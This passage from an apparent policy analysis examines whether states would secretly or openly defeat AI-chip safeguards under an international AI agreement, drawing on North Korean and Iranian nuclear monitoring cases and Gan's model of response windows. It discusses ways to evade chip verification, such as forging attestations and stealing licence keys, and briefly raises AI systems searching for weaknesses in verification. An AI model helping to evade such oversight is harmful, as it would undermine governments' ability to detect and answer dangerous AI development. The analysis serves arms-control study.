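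This evidence has two weaknesses. The list contains only states that were caught. Also, nuclear safeguards do not physically lock anything, so a state with centrifuges can change what it enriches without first breaking a mechanism. The nuclear cases therefore resemble a verification-based agreement much more than a ruleset-based one.

Fear of attack is probably the strongest reason for secrecy. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb*, described the "window of vulnerability" Iran would have faced if it had openly raced to build a bomb. By 2022 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a few weeks, but turning it into a warhead might have taken another year or two. During that time, other states would have known what Iran was doing, and Iran would have had no bomb to deter them. A secret programme would have let Iran build a small arsenal before revealing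 it. A state leaving an AI agreement would face the same problem if its chips stopped reporting months before it had the capability it sought.

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) distinguishes four ways in which states pursue nuclear weapons: sprinting openly, hiding, sheltering behind a powerful ally, and hedging. According to an NDU Press review (2024) of Narang's later book, a state's choice depends partly on how vulnerable it is to outside intervention. A great power with nuclear weapons would have less reason to fear an attack on its data centres, so it might break an AI agreement openly where a smaller state would do so secretly.

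Secrecy is also easier when the forbidden work needs few chips, because a small project uses less power and involves fewer people. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Petrie and Aarne mention as one of the larger known deceptions of this type, dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. A project of that size could plausibly alter a few thousand chips, but probably not a million. A few thousand chips would also give a state a bigger advantage if strict limits stopped everyone else from using theirs.

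If a state needs two more years of work after unlocking the chips, defeating the safeguards openly gives its rivals two years to respond, so it has good reason to hide. But it also has to keep the secret for longer. At a 0.5% daily chance of exposure, a secret has a 55% chance of lasting 120 days and only about a 3% chance of lasting two years. A long project therefore favours secrecy only when the state is confident it can avoid exposure. Otherwise it favours compliance.

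The last reason to prefer secret defeat is deniability. If caught, a state that uses a firmware flaw can say the chips malfunctioned, and one that diverts chips can say they were lost. Either can also blame a company or a rogue agency. Governments that want to avoid a confrontation may accept even a weak excuse. A state that has turned off attestation on 100,000 chips and expelled the inspectors has no such excuse.

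### Conditions that favour openness

A state has the clearest reason to defeat safeguards openly when it can unlock its whole fleet quickly. If it can free 100,000 chips in a day, hiding the unlocking gains it very little time, and forging normal reports from all those chips for months could be difficult. The other parties might also find and fix a software flaw, and chips that need regular firmware updates would then lock unless they installed the fix. A government that knew of such a flaw would have a reason to use it before somebody else discovered it.

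Designers can make fast methods less likely. In the design that puts thousands of security blocks on each chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Stealing the keys that sign the licences would still be a fast method, because a thief who copied them could produce unlimited valid licences. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key and requiring several parties to sign.

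Needing little time to finish has a similar effect. If a state can unlock its chips at once and then needs only 40 days of training, others have less than four weeks left when they conclude that it has defected. The state may judge that no government can organise much of a response in that time. Iran, by contrast, would have needed weeks to produce the uranium but a year or more to build the warhead.

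A state may also expect its rivals to do nothing. In Gan's model, a country restarts its own programme only if the strategic value it would recover is greater than the added cost of development and the added risk of catastrophe. In the main example, the recovered value is 1.2 and the added cost and risk total 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. In a more dangerous scenario, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring deters its rival. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible again. Rivals who greatly fear a race may therefore invite defection from a government that fears it less, and that government would gain little by hiding what it was doing.

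Exposure may also already be likely. In 2006 Iran resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom, where it later began to prepare an enrichment plant. It declared the site only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were preparing to reveal it and staying silent would no longer have helped. Samore describes how foreign agencies repeatedly penetrated Iran's nuclear programme: an exile group published details of it in 2002, German intelligence obtained documents from Iranian scientists in 2006, and Israeli agents stole an archive in 2018. A government whose programme has been penetrated this often should assume a high daily chance of exposure, which in the extension above makes openness better than secrecy, though still worse than compliance.

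Some states may want others to see them break an agreement's limits. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran waited a year and then announced that it would exceed one more of the deal's limits every two months, and would reverse each step if it got sanctions relief. Samore calls this "creep out". The early steps were small, such as enriching uranium to 5% when the limit was 3.67%. In 2021, Iran moved to 20% and then 60%. The European parties threatened to restore UN sanctions but held back for fear of upsetting the negotiations.

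A state in an AI agreement could copy Iran's tactic by withholding attestations from one data centre and offering to resume them in return for a concession. The warning would be real but ambiguous, because other governments could not tell whether the state was bargaining or starting a breakout. The tactic is also dangerous for the state that uses it. Samore judged in 2022 that it had worked for Iran, but warned that it would become harder to sustain. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that the strikes proved that Iran's strategy had failed.

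Finally, a government may want to leave lawfully. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw after a notice period, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that gives notice can argue that it has kept its word, and its allies may find it easier to support it. In a ruleset-based agreement, however, lawful withdrawal would not unlock the chips, so the parties would have to decide in advance whether a departing state has a right to have its chips unlocked. Without that right, even a state that had given proper notice would have to attack the hardware, and other states could not easily tell it from an aggressor.

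### Preparing in secret and breaking openly

A state can also prepare in secret and then alter its chips openly, and for many defectors this would be the best plan.

With these invented numbers, a state has the best chance of winning if it prepares in secret and then defeats the safeguards openly. Suppose the preparations take 180 days with a 0.1% daily chance of exposure, so they have about an 84% chance of staying secret. If the state has a 0.75 chance of winning once it completes them, and 0.5 if it is caught, its overall chance is about 0.71. Open defeat without preparation gives 0.6. Keeping the 220-day breakout secret as well, at a 0.5% daily chance of exposure, gives about 0.61. Secret preparation followed by open defeat is worth 0.96, compared with 1 for complying, so complying is slightly better. If the prepared state's chance of winning were 0.8 instead, the value would rise to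 about 1.01 and defecting would be slightly better. A small improvement in the defector's preparations could therefore undo an agreement that looked stable.

The best moment to stop hiding depends on what another day of secrecy gains and what it risks. A state should stay hidden for one more day as long as:

gain in chance of winning > daily chance of exposure × (current chance of winning − chance if caught)

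Suppose a state would have a 70% chance of winning if it broke the agreement openly today, but 50% if it were caught first. If the daily chance of exposure is 0.5%, another day of secrecy has to raise the state's chance of winning by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If secretly altering 100,000 chips over 100 days would raise that chance by ten points, each day adds 0.1 points, and the state gains nothing by keeping the work secret. Work in a small laboratory, with a 0.1% daily chance of exposure, is worth hiding for a gain of just over 0.02 points a day. States would therefore tend to go public around the time they started altering chips in large numbers.

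A government can also start preparing before it has decided to defect. Narang, quoted in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, says that hedging states "put the pieces in place to exercise the option quickly if they decide to", and names Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as examples. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that studies how to break the chip mechanisms but never tampers with a chip in use. Aarne and Petrie place such private research among the milder forms of uncooperative behaviour.

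Under a ruleset-based agreement, even honest states would have a reason to run such a laboratory, because a state with no way to unlock its own chips would be helpless if a rival found one first. If every party prepared for this, each could leave quickly, and the locks would provide much less delay than intended. If a laboratory were discovered, its purpose would also be hard to judge, because the same research can help a state escape the locks or help everyone repair them. To reduce these problems, the agreement could require parties to declare this research and share any flaws they find, although a state would be tempted to keep its best discovery to itself.

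Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more aggressive version in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The defector first undermines the verification system, then secretly starts using AI to improve AI. It keeps copying its models and research to a safe place, and prepares to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as the secret is out. Its chips might still be attesting normally on the last day. Forethought worries that millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could search for weaknesses in the verification system, and proposes that all AI systems have safeguards against doing this. It admits this is tricky, because strengthening the system also requires people and AI systems to study its weaknesses.

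### How the type of agreement changes the choice

Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements create different incentives because they leave the other states in different positions after a defection. Under a verification-based agreement, the other states' chips can already run forbidden work, so those states can start it as soon as they detect a defection. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the other states' chips are still locked after the defector unlocks its own.

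In the earlier example, other states needed 14 days to conclude that a breakout had begun. Under verification, they could start racing on day 14. Under a ruleset, if they also needed 180 days to work out how to unlock their chips, they could not begin altering them until day 194. The locks would have slowed the defector too, but if it had already worked out in secret how to unlock its chips, the agreement would then hold back only its rivals.

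Under verification, open defection brings almost no head start, so the chance of winning is close to 0.5 and secret defection is at least as good unless secrecy has serious drawbacks. Under a ruleset, a fast fleet-wide method can make open defeat attractive. If it raised the chance of winning to 0.8 because rivals' chips stayed locked, open defeat would be worth 1.08, more than compliance. Being caught would also harm a secret defector less, because rivals' chips would still be locked. If a secret defector that was caught still had a 0.7 chance of winning, secret defeat would beat open defeat only when s was above 0.5.

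Aarne and Petrie expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable, provided that verification alone can address the dangers that led to the agreement. They argue that a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. They especially worry about one-sided failure under a ruleset, in which a state finds a flaw that frees its own chips and then refuses to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound. If changing the rules required signatures from most parties instead of all, the others could release their chips without the defector's signature. This would not work with only two blocs, because a bloc that could change the rules alone would not be bound by them.

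Verification has its own danger, because the parties would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn all of them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn of an extremely rapid and dangerous race. They add that the danger might discourage defection. If governments put P(doom) at 20% instead of 10%, a state would need an 83% chance of winning before defection was worthwhile, instead of 74%. But the overhang deters defection only if governments recognise the danger, and it makes the outcome worse if the agreement fails anyway. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues more generally that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off than before, because more computing power has built up by the time development resumes.

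Rulesets are meant to prevent this sudden collapse. If the locks hold, a state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without them, which would give others time to react. States that are falling behind in AI would also get a lasting guarantee that the leaders could not change the rules without their consent, so they would have less reason to use military force while they still could. In theory a ruleset could also reduce the need for inspections, although Aarne and Petrie accept that inspectors would still have to look for tampering. They also doubt that engineers can yet write rules that let a chip recognise every dangerous computation. As a compromise, they propose that chips block the most dangerous kinds of training outright, and that the rest be verified through safety tests and reports.

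They prefer verification except where a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A verification-based agreement would then be unstable, because it depends on the ability to respond. They estimate that, with nearly real-time verification, the decisive action would have to take only hours for this exception to apply, and in April 2025 they did not find that plausible.

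A verification-based agreement would be in trouble if a defector could finish before other governments responded. Chips might stop reporting within an hour, but governments would need days or weeks to agree on what this meant and restart their own programmes. Asking whether a defector could finish within hours is therefore too strict a test.

The time a defector needs could also shrink during the agreement. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, Forethought estimates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. A burst of progress that would have taken a year without the pause would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures are guesses multiplied together, and limits on computing power could prevent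 most of the growth. The trend is milder in Gan's model, where the time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to under six in the first two years of a pause. If a defector came to need less time than governments need to react, the argument for verification would no longer hold, and the parties would need either locks on their chips or far fewer chips.

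## What happened when states openly disabled nuclear monitoring?

North Korea and Iran have both openly cut off nuclear monitoring. Iraq, Syria and Iran have hidden nuclear work from inspectors. In each case, the historical record shows roughly how much time other states had to respond and what they did with it.

### North Korea, 2002–2006

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for two power reactors and heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and used seals and cameras to check that the old reactor and the plant for extracting plutonium remained shut, but nothing physically stopped North Korea from restarting them.

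In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil suspended deliveries from December, and North Korea then ended its nuclear freeze.

| Date | Event | Days after the first seals were cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the restart and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | −9 |
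| 21 December 2002 | It cuts most of the seals at the reactor and disables surveillance equipment | 0 |
| 22–24 December 2002 | It does the same at the spent fuel pond, the fuel factory and the plutonium plant | 1–3 |
| 27 December 2002 | It orders the inspectors to leave | 6 |
| 31 December 2002 | The last two inspectors are due to leave | 10 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), effective the next day | 20 |
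| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's Board of Governors refers the matter to the UN Security Council | 53 |
| 9 April 2003 | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | 1,388 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions | 1,393 |

Most of these dates come from two IAEA documents, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) and the later *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The fact sheet dates the first seal-cutting to 22 December, but the 2002 report, written within days of the event, dates it to 21 December.

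According to The Independent, North Korean officials broke hundreds of seals and taped over cameras at several plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned of this immediately. North Korea had announced its plans nine days earlier, and inspectors at the site told the agency's Vienna headquarters what had happened.

The warning was shorter than the gap of 1,388 days, or almost three years and ten months, suggests. The pond held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. Southeast Missourian's *N. Korea moves to restart its nuke program* reported a warning from Joseph Biden, then a senator, that North Korea could build four or five more weapons "within months" if it began to reprocess them. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June 2003, and the American scientist Siegfried Hecker saw the empty pond the following January. Other states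 therefore had about six months to keep that plutonium out of bombs.

In the first weeks, the response to North Korea consisted of letters and resolutions. The IAEA's director general repeatedly asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place, and North Korean officials eventually told him they would not answer his latest letter. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq and said it wanted a diplomatic solution. An attack on the Yongbyon nuclear site would also have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Six-country talks began in August 2003, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees, but it tested a nuclear bomb about a year later.

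North Korea also exploited the treaty's three-month notice period. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether that was valid. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that a state that suspends its notice must serve the full notice period again if it later decides to withdraw.

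North Korea later repeated the sequence much faster. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown and left on 16 April 2009, after North Korea ended all cooperation. It carried out its second nuclear test 39 days later, on 25 May. North Korea already had weapons when the inspectors left, so their departure gave other states very little warning of anything new.

### The twelve-month target for Iran

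The American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal wanted Iran to need at least twelve months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They judged that this would leave enough time to detect an attempt and respond, by force if necessary.

Physicists measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which each produce about 0.9 units a year:

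5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

The real estimates also accounted for the small stock of low-enriched uranium Iran could keep, which would have saved some of the work, and the time its engineers would have needed to reconnect the centrifuges. The target did not include the time needed to build a warhead.

Estimates of Iran's breakout time fell sharply after the country began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at probably less than a week. Iran had more and better centrifuges by then, but its stock of 60% enriched uranium mattered most, because enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work of enriching it to 90%. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material in June 2025. By the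 IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

When a state's breakout time is less than a week, even instant detection gives less than a week of warning before it has enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Iran reached that point mostly in the open, while inspectors were still measuring its uranium stock.

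### How inspectors lost track of Iran's programme

Inspectors measure nuclear material once, then use seals, cameras and records to confirm that nobody has moved or altered it between visits. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If this continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never recover some of the history. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel so quickly that the IAEA could no longer check whether it was the original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement. If it was a replacement, the earlier fuel could have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

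Iran broke the continuity of IAEA monitoring in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, and shut them out of the workshops that make centrifuges. Cameras there kept recording, but Iran held on to the footage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later told its Board that confidence in maintaining continuity "had been declining over time", according to Crisis Group. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 cameras. Grossi warned that after three or four weeks the IAEA would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened.

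Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. By May 2025 the IAEA had admitted that it no longer had continuity of knowledge of the programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). Uncounted centrifuges could equip a secret plant, so good monitoring of the declared plants was no longer enough. A state could create the same problem in an AI agreement by continuing attestation at its registered data centres while keeping inspectors out of its chip factories.

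The second break concerned the uranium itself. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

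In September 2025 Iran agreed to a procedure for resuming inspections, but it ended the agreement in November after the IAEA passed another resolution criticizing it. Iran's foreign minister blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, but an IAEA report from a week before the resolution had found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still going on in the autumn.

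The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that in early June inspectors had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and that the IAEA could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images from earlier in the year had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Bushehr was also the only site inspectors had visited in the latest quarter.

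Iran's intentions are unclear. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack, but also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume inspections when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026) quotes Iran's nuclear chief as saying on 29 November that inspectors would have to wait until the IAEA condemned the attacks. A government secretly building a bomb would keep inspectors away from its uranium, but so might one that feared inspection reports would help its enemies choose targets. The missing reports are therefore weaker evidence of a breakout than they would have been if Iran had expelled the inspectors in peacetime.

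The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 454 days after finding it non-compliant. It had a legal duty to report, but put this off at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). North Korea's referral came 53 days after the first seals were cut. Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted to report Iran, but new UN sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Britain, France and Germany had already used a mechanism in the 2015 deal to restore earlier UN sanctions in September 2025, but this did not bring the inspectors back.

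Part of the difficulty is legal. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that states have never agreed how to define non-compliance with nuclear inspections. This lets the Board treat each case on its merits, but governments can also argue over whether a partial refusal is serious enough to act on.

### How secret programmes came to light

During the 1980s, the IAEA checked declared nuclear fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, while Iraq hid some of its enrichment work in other buildings there. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and build one bomb by April 1991. On that schedule, it could have done much of the work between inspections.

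Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the crash programme, and other states learned the extent of Iraq's work only after it lost the war. Inspectors with much stronger powers found the enrichment equipment that summer, after Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying some of it. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-grade material by its own enrichment. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that the shock led governments to make inspections much stronger. One result was the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in 2021.

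Syria got further with its main facility, a secret reactor that US officials believed it began building in 2001. Israeli agents reportedly obtained photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer in early 2007, and Israel bombed the building on 6 September that year. The reactor was nearly ready to run but had not produced any plutonium. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building, but IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium.

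Iran declared Fordow, its mountain site near Qom, on 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. Iran had designed the site for about 3,000 centrifuges, but inspectors found none installed when they arrived in October. Iran continued the project under inspection, began enriching uranium there about two years later, and from late 2022 used the site to make uranium enriched to 60%.

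Syria hid its reactor for about six years and Iran hid its Fordow enrichment plant for about three, but neither had a bomb when the secrecy ended. North Korea openly broke the seals on its nuclear facilities and did get a bomb. Openly disabling monitoring was not necessarily the better strategy, because the length of the warning mattered less than how other states were willing to respond. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor about six months after obtaining photographs of it, while North Korea's neighbours had far longer before its first test and did not stop it.

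These cases also leave out programmes that nobody discovered. South Africa built six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT, dismantled them, and admitted this only in 1993. It broke no inspection agreement by building them, but its case shows that a government can finish a weapon without publicly revealing it. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, which is encouraging, but only a few attempts to cheat them are known.

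### What the nuclear cases can teach an AI agreement

These cases show what can happen after a state openly defeats safeguards, but they are too few to show how often it leads to a forbidden capability. North Korea built a bomb after cutting off its inspectors, and Iran, as far as outsiders know, has not built one. Even if the two cases were comparable, a 95% confidence interval for the rate, based on one bomb in two cases, would run from about 1% to 99%.

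Other states can see open interference quickly. Although the IAEA's seals in North Korea were easy to cut, they served their purpose of revealing tampering. But the IAEA also had people at Yongbyon who could report what they saw, and North Korea had explained its plans in writing. A remote verifier would probably notice just as quickly if chips stopped attesting, but would have a harder time finding out why.

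Partial non-cooperation may be more common than ending all cooperation at once. Iran reduced inspectors' access over more than four years before inspections stopped altogether, and at each stage it left some access that other governments did not want to lose. A state could do the same with chips, for example by keeping its commercial data centres under monitoring while withdrawing its military ones.

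The analogy is weakest on speed. North Korea had to reprocess thousands of radioactive fuel rods and then turn the plutonium into a working device. If nothing locked the chips, a data centre's operators could switch to forbidden work within hours, although the training might still take months. A twelve-month target would also be much harder to set for AI, because its breakout times are so hard to predict.

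A state that defects from an AI agreement may also be more powerful than North Korea was in 2002 or Iran was in 2021, when both were weak states facing stronger opponents. The main parties to an AI agreement would probably include the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and can veto Security Council resolutions against themselves.

Computation leaves less physical evidence than nuclear work. The Board's 2025 finding against Iran concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, and inspectors could still detect them more than 15 years later. Once operators wipe an AI chip's memory, it holds no comparable trace of the models it trained. Electricity records might show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was computing.

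A gap in monitoring would be harder to repair for AI chips than for uranium. If inspectors return to Iran, they can look for the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, weigh what they find and demand an explanation for any shortfall. Inspectors returning to a data centre after six months might find every chip in place and undamaged, even if the state had used the chips to train a forbidden model and stored a copy elsewhere.

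## Could other states act on the warning in time?

A warning is useful only if other states can choose a response and carry it out before the defector finishes. They first have to work out who stopped the chips from reporting and why. They then have to decide what to do, and their decision takes more time to have an effect.

Open defeat makes attribution easier, especially if the government announces what it is doing, but the political decision may take longest. The IAEA's Board took 53 days to refer North Korea to the Security Council and 454 days to refer Iran. In its critique of Plan A, Forethought worries more about the political decision than about detection or the means of responding. It fears that a few days of deliberation could be fatal if a defector could build superintelligence within a week.

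In the hypothetical 220-day breakout, other states take 14 days to conclude that it has begun, including the time needed for attribution. Suppose they then need 30 days to decide on a response and 60 days to carry it out. If the defector has to alter its chips one by one, they have 206 days of warning and finish responding 116 days before the breakout is complete. If it has nothing to unlock, they have 106 days of warning and finish 16 days before. If it also needs only 40 days of development, they have 26 days of warning, and the defector finishes before they have decided how to respond.

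### A window that shrinks during a pause

The time to respond may shrink even while every country complies. Gan models a leading country and a follower that have both paused AI development, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a shorter estimate of around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if the United States paused alone.

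Gan then subtracts the time that the leader needs to restart its own programme:

response window = follower's catch-up time − leader's restart time

This window is the longest the leader can take to discover the breakout and still respond in time. (The response window in the 220-day example also subtracts the time already spent on detection.)

Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. Discovering a breakout within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so ten months is too slow.

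With a shorter window, countries must discover cheating sooner to deter it, and faster discovery costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, where the leader can restart instantly, both countries would pay for monitoring that uncovers a secret breakout after 18 months on average, but not for anything faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average discovery time needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay for it? |
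|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31.3 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 26.8 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22.5 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 18.5 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15.0 months | No |

These averages are longer than the catch-up times because the example needs only a 32% chance of timely discovery to deter cheating.

The most that both countries will pay for monitoring just covers its cost when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and voluntary cooperation cannot be sustained after that. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when a new breakout could no longer succeed before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader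 is slow to restart. It lasts until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two.

States have less time to act when they are more alike. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. This is a problem for Plan A, which Forethought expects to bring China's computing power close to that of the United States. The parties could gain some time by committing to the same safety research, which extends cooperation to month 25.5 in the main example.

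All these dates depend on the scenario's assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's work, and chose illustrative values for the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. Yet in the same model, if the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months to restart, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The deadline for responding therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

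### What prompt notice of open defeat would change

In Gan's model, the leader learns of a secret breakout through a "finding". Findings arrive at random, but the countries can raise the average rate by paying for more monitoring. Findings are public and always true. The model does not include open breakouts.

If the follower openly defeated the chip safeguards, the leader would almost certainly find out within about two weeks. At month 24, the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up. If the leader took two weeks to conclude that a breakout had begun and two months to restart, it would have more than three months to spare. The follower would end up in a race, which is worth less to it than cooperating, so an open breakout would still not be worthwhile at month 24.

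However, the agreement would still end at month 18.9, because the follower could still cheat in secret and deterring that would take as much monitoring as before. Chip mechanisms would extend the agreement only if they also made secret cheating easier or cheaper to detect. Prompt notice would also not slow the growth in computing power or persuade a government that fears a race to enter one.

Gan's model also leaves out locks on the leader's own chips. If the leader needed six months to unlock them, deterrence would hold as long as the follower could catch up within 12.89 months, which it could do even at the start. Locks on the follower's chips would lengthen its catch-up time, unless it had prepared in secret.

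### Restarting development

Under a verification-based agreement, a country could respond to a defection by restarting forbidden development within days, though it might take longer to reassemble its research teams. This response works equally well whether the defector's chips are locked or unlocked, because it does nothing to the defector's hardware. Restarting protects the balance of power, but it means no longer trying to prevent the forbidden capability. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race.

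A restart after a false alarm could turn an innocent outage into a real race. The accused country would see its rival break the agreement and would have good reason to do the same. The two could agree to stop again, but both would keep what they had learned in the meantime. Gan's model cannot measure the harm from this mistake, because in the model a country that has restarted cannot stop again.

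A safer first step would be to recall the researchers and prepare the code while keeping the chips on permitted work. This would make a later restart faster and would be easy to reverse. The country should announce it in advance, because secret preparations would also look like a breakout.

### Refusing licences and chip supplies

If operating licences last a few days, refusing to renew them stops locked chips within days. If the only limit is flexHEG's three-month firmware lifetime, stopping them could take three months. Neither limit affects chips that the defector has already unlocked.

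In the 220-day example, the state has altered 14,000 of its million chips by the time other states conclude that it has defected. Even if they could disable the remaining 986,000 at once, the breakout might still take only 220 days, because engineers could probably alter a disabled chip as easily as a working one. Disabling the chips would put pressure on the government mainly by depriving its companies and public services of almost all their AI computing.

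If the alarm were false, an innocent country would suffer that damage. Even if the issuer restored the licences quickly, the country's government might decide never again to depend on chips that a rival can switch off, and start looking for a way to unlock them. Refusing licences only for the silent site would do less harm.

Cutting off new chips works much more slowly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a country outside an agreement would gradually lose its useful hardware as chips wore out and became obsolete. That is true over several years, but at a failure rate of 5% a year, only about 1,600 of 100,000 unlocked chips would fail during 120 days of development.

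The effectiveness of a supply ban also depends on who defects. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the agreement, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. If China or the United States defected, a ban by the remaining members would be much less effective. Members could easily lift a ban imposed by mistake, but by then the accused country might have begun building factories to make chips without safeguards.

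### Sanctions

Governments can announce trade restrictions or freeze assets within days, but sanctions usually take months or years to change a policy, and unlocked chips keep running in the meantime. The MIRI team cites the "crippling sanctions" against North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea kept its weapons. Sanctions would probably work better as a known threat that makes a government less willing to defect.

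Sanctions and similar measures are easier to reverse after a false alarm than an attack would be, but they can still make a dispute worse. North Korea ended its nuclear freeze after other countries suspended its fuel deliveries. A country facing sanctions over a network fault that was mistaken for a violation might likewise stop cooperating with the inspectors who could clear it.

### Sabotage and attack

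Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on the project's staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
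3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
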